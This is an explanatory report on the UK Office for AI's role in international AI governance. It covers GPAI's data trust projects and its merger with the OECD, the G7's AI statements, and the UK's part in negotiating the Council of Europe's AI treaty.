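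GPAI's resulting climate report, *Enabling Data Sharing for Social Benefit Through Data Trusts*, was optimistic only about the London proposal. Under it, cyclists would contribute data through a mobile app, and trustees would decide which outside organisations could use it. The researchers also wrote a plan for setting up the trust, covering recruitment, governance, technology and income. They had not settled whether UK data protection law would let cyclists hand their data rights to a trustee, and this could be a serious obstacle. The other two proposals, in India and Peru, looked less feasible, partly because local law did not provide the necessary data rights.

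The researchers acknowledged that they had not spoken directly to London cyclists or displaced communities in Peru, and had met few Indian farmers. The designs therefore relied on published research and on people who worked with these groups.

The researchers were also cautious about data trusts in general. Communities were already managing data together without trustees who had fiduciary duties, so the need for such trustees "remains to be proven". The researchers thought a proper test might require both a data trust and a similar organisation without trustees to "go wrong", to see which protected people better. They also warned that even the London trust might never collect enough data to be useful to AI developers, although planners might still find the data useful.

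Philp said that the UK's money had made "a significant contribution to turning data trust theory into practice". This was an overstatement, because the project had produced only a design and a plan. In November 2022, GPAI wrote that city authorities could adopt the London design and invited interested parties to get in touch, but it did not name any city that had adopted it. By then the working group had turned to climate migration around Lake Chad and accepted advice to consider a broader range of data institutions. The OECD's 2024 report credits the UK with creating data trusts, but GPAI had not reported building one by the end of 2022.

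The data justice project may have had somewhat more effect, at least within GPAI. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, worked with 12 organisations from low- and middle-income countries to write guides on how data collection and AI can leave out or harm marginalised groups. The working group later condensed the research into a policy brief and two short introductions. GPAI said some of this material had begun to shape its projects on biodiversity and data institutions, but it did not report that any government had changed a policy because of it.

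### Was GPAI worth having?

The most detailed public criticism is by Brookings, which supported merging GPAI with the OECD's work on AI. It identifies three faults.

1. Canada and France had too much control. Their centres oversaw all the substantive work, so other members felt little ownership of it, and other organisations had no clear way to contribute.
2. GPAI had no stable budget. The founders attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Governments also found it very difficult to give money to centres that belonged to other governments. The uncertainty led to high staff turnover.
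3. Members and experts disagreed about GPAI's purpose. Many experts expected to recommend policy, whereas the US and some large European countries wanted policy to remain with governments and bodies like the OECD. They expected GPAI to supply practical tools for carrying it out.

Brookings concluded that this confusion frustrated the experts and led to "a dearth of useful outputs". Meanwhile, the OECD's own expert network was producing things governments could use, such as a definition of AI and ways to classify AI systems and track AI incidents.

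The British experience supports some of these criticisms. No one had committed to using the data trust project's results, as one would expect if GPAI's purpose was unclear. But the UK and Singapore both found ways to fund the data governance group's projects, so the obstacles to foreign funding could be overcome. The UK also seems to have had more influence than the first criticism suggests, with a British co-chair of the Steering Committee and a British official in Montreal.

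GPAI's supporters emphasised the range of people it brought together. Philp cited a report on AI and climate change, which GPAI presented at the COP26 climate conference in 2021. Researchers in the UK, Germany and Canada wrote it, and experts from France, Sweden and the US oversaw their work. Brookings called GPAI's growth from 15 founders to 29 members, including Brazil, Argentina and Senegal, an impressive diplomatic achievement. This is a reasonable defence of GPAI as a forum, but it doesn't address the complaint about the usefulness of its research.

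When GPAI began in 2020, OECD officials responded to concerns about overlap by saying they expected GPAI's technical projects to provide evidence for the OECD's policy work, and GPAI's experts to benefit from the OECD's policy analysis. This division of work was less clear by 2024, when both bodies had expert groups working on data. GPAI's members then endorsed a merger intended to reduce "costs and duplication".

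### The merger with the OECD's work

A dispute over hosting forced a decision about GPAI's future. Canada and France had agreed with the OECD that it would host GPAI's secretariat until December 2023. According to GPAI's merger proposal (GPAI, 2024), members failed to negotiate a replacement and extended the arrangement for six months. A working group, initially of 18 members, met five times and offered two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move the secretariat elsewhere, or form a single partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name. Members chose the second option in March 2024 and announced it at a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July.

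The new partnership initially had 44 member countries, made up of the OECD's 38 members and six others that belonged only to GPAI. All members have equal rights, whether or not they belong to the OECD. The merger combined the OECD's and GPAI's experts, and the OECD's working party on AI joined GPAI's governments in a single Plenary, which meets at least twice a year. The UK had a seat on the leadership of both bodies at the time, although the Office for AI no longer had a separate name.

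The merger addressed the main complaints but made the experts somewhat less independent. Projects now feed more directly into OECD policy. However, the Plenary must approve, by consensus, any publication that carries the GPAI name. Governments can therefore block a report they dislike, which is close to the concern *Nature* raised in 2019.

In 2026 GPAI has 46 member countries plus the EU, and more than 500 experts. The UK and the US are both still members, according to the OECD's page *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Only Malta and Saudi Arabia have joined since the merger. Saudi Arabia's membership fits poorly with the founders' commitment to "shared democratic values", but the formal requirements for new members are now to adhere to the OECD Recommendation, play a proactive role in responsible AI and be able to nominate suitable experts. New members pay €20,000 a year. GPAI's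 ministers met most recently in New Delhi in February 2026, alongside India's AI Impact Summit.

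## What part did the Office play in G7 and Council of Europe discussions before 2023?

The Office for AI regularly took part in the Council of Europe's work on an AI treaty. One of its officials, Rose Woolhouse, attended at least five meetings between November 2021 and January 2023, usually with lawyers or officials from other departments. There is no comparable evidence of its role in the G7, where leaders' and ministers' joint statements do not name the officials who prepared them.

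### The G7 statements

The G7 published two statements on AI in 2018, under Canada's presidency. Innovation ministers issued one in Montreal in March, and in June leaders issued the other, the Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence. The leaders made twelve commitments, including to promote "human-centric" AI, pay for research that would earn public trust, retrain workers and protect personal data. They also opposed trade practices such as forcing foreign companies to hand over their technology. The Montreal statement came a month before the AI Sector Deal that led to the Office.

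The UK held the G7 presidency in 2021, and Oliver Dowden, the secretary of state at DCMS, chaired a meeting of digital and technology ministers on 28 April. Their declaration mainly covered telecoms supply chains, technical standards, cross-border data flows, online safety, competition in digital markets and electronic trade documents. AI was not a main subject, and none of the four annexes is about it. The annex on standards comes closest, because ministers supported standards that industry and other interested groups develop together, an approach the UK also favoured for AI.

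None of these documents mentions the Office. Dowden's department was one of its two parent departments, so the Office's staff may have contributed to the British position in 2021, but the declaration is not evidence that they did.

### From a study to a treaty

The Council of Europe worked more slowly, but towards a binding agreement. In September 2019 its Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, set up the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI). Under its terms of reference, CAHAI had until the end of 2021 to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. A later committee would draft any treaty. CAHAI first met on 18–20 November 2019 and elected Gregor Strojin of Slovenia as chair (Council of Europe, 2019).

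CAHAI produced a feasibility study in 2020 and spent much of 2021 on a list of possible elements for a treaty. Its legal group settled most of the list that November. Delegates agreed to give social scoring and certain uses of biometrics as examples of AI that countries might prohibit. Some wanted the Committee of Ministers to decide whether a treaty should cover technology with both civilian and military uses. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021) records a position by name only for Russia, which was then still a member, so it does not show what the UK argued.

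The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over in 2022 with a mandate to write the treaty itself. Its chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, presented a "zero draft" in September. The draft would give people the right to know when they were interacting with an AI system and to have a person review decisions that AI had substantially influenced. It also raised the possibility of banning some forms of emotion recognition and social scoring. This went well beyond the voluntary principles that the UK government had proposed at home two months earlier.

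Several delegations were cautious about the draft, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the September meeting. They warned against rules that would burden innovation, questioned how many of the provisions should be binding, and suggested focusing on public authorities. These positions resemble British policy at the time, but the report does not name the delegations, and the UK may not have been one of them.

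### Who represented the UK

In late 2021 the UK sent different people to CAHAI's two main working groups. Woolhouse, then head of the Office's Europe desk, attended the legal group with two BEIS lawyers, Melissa Coutinho and Louiza Antoniades. The policy group dealt with impact assessments. For its October meeting, the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2021) lists no one from the Office, but it does list David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Damini Satija of the CDEI and Christopher Thomas, a policy adviser on AI assurance (ways of checking that AI systems are trustworthy).

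The full committees met less often. The names below come from four Council of Europe documents: the *List of Participants* (2021) for CAHAI's last meeting, a CAI attendance list (2022), CAI's *List of Decisions* (2022) and CAI's *List of Participants* (2023).

| Meeting | Office for AI | Others in the UK's entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAHAI, 30 November to 2 December 2021 | Rose Woolhouse, head of the Europe desk | David Leslie (Alan Turing Institute), Melissa Coutinho (BEIS lawyer), Megan Wilson (DCMS), Christopher Thomas (AI assurance) |
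| CAI, April 2022 | Woolhouse, head of international AI governance | Blake Bower (head of delegation), Coutinho |
| CAI, September 2022 | Woolhouse | Bower, Coutinho, Daniel Breger (Foreign Office lawyer) |
| CAI, January 2023 | Woolhouse and James Fardy, international policy adviser | Bower, Wayne Holmes (University College London) |

Woolhouse is the only person who appears in all four rows, and her change of title suggests that the Office's international work had grown by 2022. However, Bower led the delegation, rather than the Office. He also sat on CAI's Bureau, the small group of members that helps the chair run the committee. He was director of digital and technology policy. The lists do not give his department, but it was probably DCMS, which was responsible for that subject.

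The UK seems to have treated the negotiations mainly as a matter of technology policy. In September 2022, Denmark, Germany, Norway and Portugal sent only officials from their justice ministries, while the UK sent nobody from its own. The UK did send lawyers from BEIS and the Foreign Office to that meeting, but its entry for January 2023 lists no government lawyer.

These lists are good evidence of who attended but weak evidence of influence, because they don't record who spoke, who wrote the delegation's instructions or which minister approved them. They also include British people who did not represent the government, such as Tim Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee on AI and attended CAHAI's last meeting as an independent expert.

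### The Turing Institute's impact assessment

The best-documented British contribution to the substance of the work came from the Alan Turing Institute. CAHAI's policy group had outlined a method for assessing AI systems, which became known as the Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law Impact Assessment (HUDERIA). The Council of Europe's secretariat asked the institute to turn the outline into something organisations could use, and Leslie presented the resulting 355-page document in October 2021.

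HUDERIA looks beyond whether a system is accurate to what it could do to people in a particular setting. Leslie and the secretariat later described five main steps. A city that wanted software to pick out benefit claims for fraud checks might apply them like this:

1. Analyse the context. The city would look at what the software was for, what data it used and whom its mistakes could hurt.
2. Involve the people affected. It would consult claimants and the organisations that advise them.
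3. Assess the risks and impacts. It might find that the software flagged disabled claimants more often, and that a wrongly stopped payment could leave someone unable to pay rent.
4. Plan how to reduce the harm. It could require an official to examine each flagged claim before stopping any money.
5. Repeat the process. It would reassess the software whenever the system or its use changed, until the city stopped using it.

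CAHAI's policy group took note of the institute's model and attached a summary of it to its report, but CAHAI did not adopt the model. Some delegations wanted each country to decide what an assessment should contain, but most of the group disagreed. In November the legal group agreed that impact assessment should be part of any treaty, though the treaty would not have to include HUDERIA itself.

Leslie had been a British member of CAHAI and sat on its Bureau, but in September 2022 he presented HUDERIA to CAI as a consultant to the secretariat and was not in the UK's delegation. The secretariat had also commissioned the original document. His work is therefore evidence of British expertise but provides little evidence of the UK government's position.

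At CAI's January 2023 meeting, Schneider suggested dealing with risk assessment at three levels: a general duty in the treaty to assess risks, a separate methodology to guide governments in doing so, and a practical model for any country that wanted one. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023), CAI agreed to treat the methodology as a separate, non-binding document and to finish the treaty first.

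Companies feared that a compulsory method would conflict with the EU AI Act, and Slovakia warned that imposing HUDERIA on the private sector would be problematic. CAI adopted the methodology in November 2024. Governments are free to ignore it, which probably made it easier to agree on and will make it less effective.

### Who should draft the treaty?

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business group that attended CAI as an observer, recorded the UK's position in a dispute over who could draft the treaty. In *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*, its account of the January 2023 meeting, the ICC wrote that the United States had proposed in September 2022 that only potential parties to the treaty, meaning governments and the EU, should belong to the drafting group. Canada and the UK spoke in support. Campaign groups, professional bodies and companies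 could attend the full committee but not the drafting sessions.

Accounts differ on whether CAI accepted the proposal in September. The ICC wrote that CAI did not formally approve it and that the minutes wrongly presented the motion as agreed. The news site Euractiv reported the same, according to Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence*. Yet the official list of decisions, dated the last day of the meeting, includes the creation of the drafting group and its restricted membership. Perhaps the chair took a lack of objections as consent, while observers were waiting for an explicit decision. The ICC's own report on the September meeting, *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022), does not mention the proposal.

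Six organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association, wrote to Schneider to complain and asked CAI to admit observers to the drafting group or at least let them watch. In January four member states supported closer observation. The ICC named Slovenia and Austria among the countries sympathetic to outside groups, and thought for a time that CAI might reverse the rule. Then the UK and the EU suggested keeping it, and the other countries agreed.

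The ICC is the only source for the UK's interventions, since the official minutes do not attribute views on this question to any country. The ICC was excluded from the drafting, so it was not a neutral observer, but it had no obvious reason to invent the UK's role. It did not say who spoke for the UK or why. Woolhouse attended both meetings and Fardy attended the second, so the Office was present when the UK took this position. The Office may have recommended the position, or Bower may have been following instructions from elsewhere in government.

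Schneider officially defended closed drafting on the grounds that governments would have to carry out the treaty and that Council of Europe practice did not require every stage of a negotiation to be open. Schneider added that outside groups had already helped CAHAI prepare its proposals and would still have a say. The full committee would meet before and after each drafting session. Within days of a session, observers would receive the new text with reasons for the changes, and they could propose amendments.

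Confidentiality was another motive. Statewatch quoted Euractiv's report that the US wanted to prevent countries' positions from becoming public. Negotiators often find it easier to compromise when they can change position in private. There was also pressure to keep the US involved. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* cites Euractiv's anonymous sources as saying that the secretariat conceded because it wanted the US to sign. The treaty would have been much less useful without the country that had most of the leading AI companies.

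Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes argued in Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) that the decision conflicted with CAI's terms of reference and with the Council of Europe's calls for democratic governance of AI. Observers had attended all of CAHAI's meetings for two years, and the three writers thought they had improved its work. The Council of Europe had also drafted its updated privacy convention openly. The writers thought CAI was following the wrong precedent, the 2001 Cybercrime Convention, which was mainly about police cooperation. Hickok and Rotenberg had represented one of the excluded organisations, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), at earlier meetings.

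They also complained that many delegates now came from economic ministries and had little expertise in human rights. They blamed this on the EU, whose officials were negotiating the AI Act at the same time. The description fits the UK's delegation fairly well, although the UK had left the EU and had relied on its business and digital departments since at least 2021.

Schneider's procedure answered much of the criticism, because observers could see and comment on drafts while governments could still change them. The refusal to let observers watch the drafting is harder to defend. Silent observers would not have slowed it, so the main reason to exclude them was secrecy, which was incomplete anyway because Statewatch published the zero draft and governments' comments on it. The exclusion continued, and ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) shows that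 civil society groups were still objecting to it in July 2023.

### Private companies and the final treaty

The later argument was over whether the treaty should cover companies as well as public bodies, as the zero draft did. In June 2023 Euractiv reported a US-led effort to exclude companies, in an article reposted as *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty*. By then the Office had moved into DSIT.

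The talks reached a stalemate in January 2024 over whether the treaty should cover private companies, according to the law firm Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The US wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies unless a country chose to include its companies, while the EU wanted it to cover companies unless a country opted out. Akin listed the UK, Canada, Israel and Japan among the US allies that had threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies.

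This claim about the UK needs some caution, because Akin's short summary gives no source for it and appears to count the UK as an observer when it was a full member. The position is still plausible, given the UK's reluctance to pass a general AI law.

CAI agreed a compromise in March 2024, and the Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on 17 May, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. Countries that join must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. They must also address the risks from other companies' use of AI, but can choose to apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Each country must declare which it has chosen.

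The second option would let the UK rely largely on its existing regulators. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, preferred the first option. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Assembly urged member states to recognise, when they ratified the convention, that it applied fully to companies.

The UK, the US and the EU signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius. Shabana Mahmood, justice secretary in the Labour government elected that July, signed for the UK. Ministers in the previous government had dropped the Office's name seven months earlier.

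The UK signed the convention in Vilnius in September 2024 but must ratify it to be bound by it. Ministers must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. As of September 2025, the UK had not ratified the convention and it was not yet in force.
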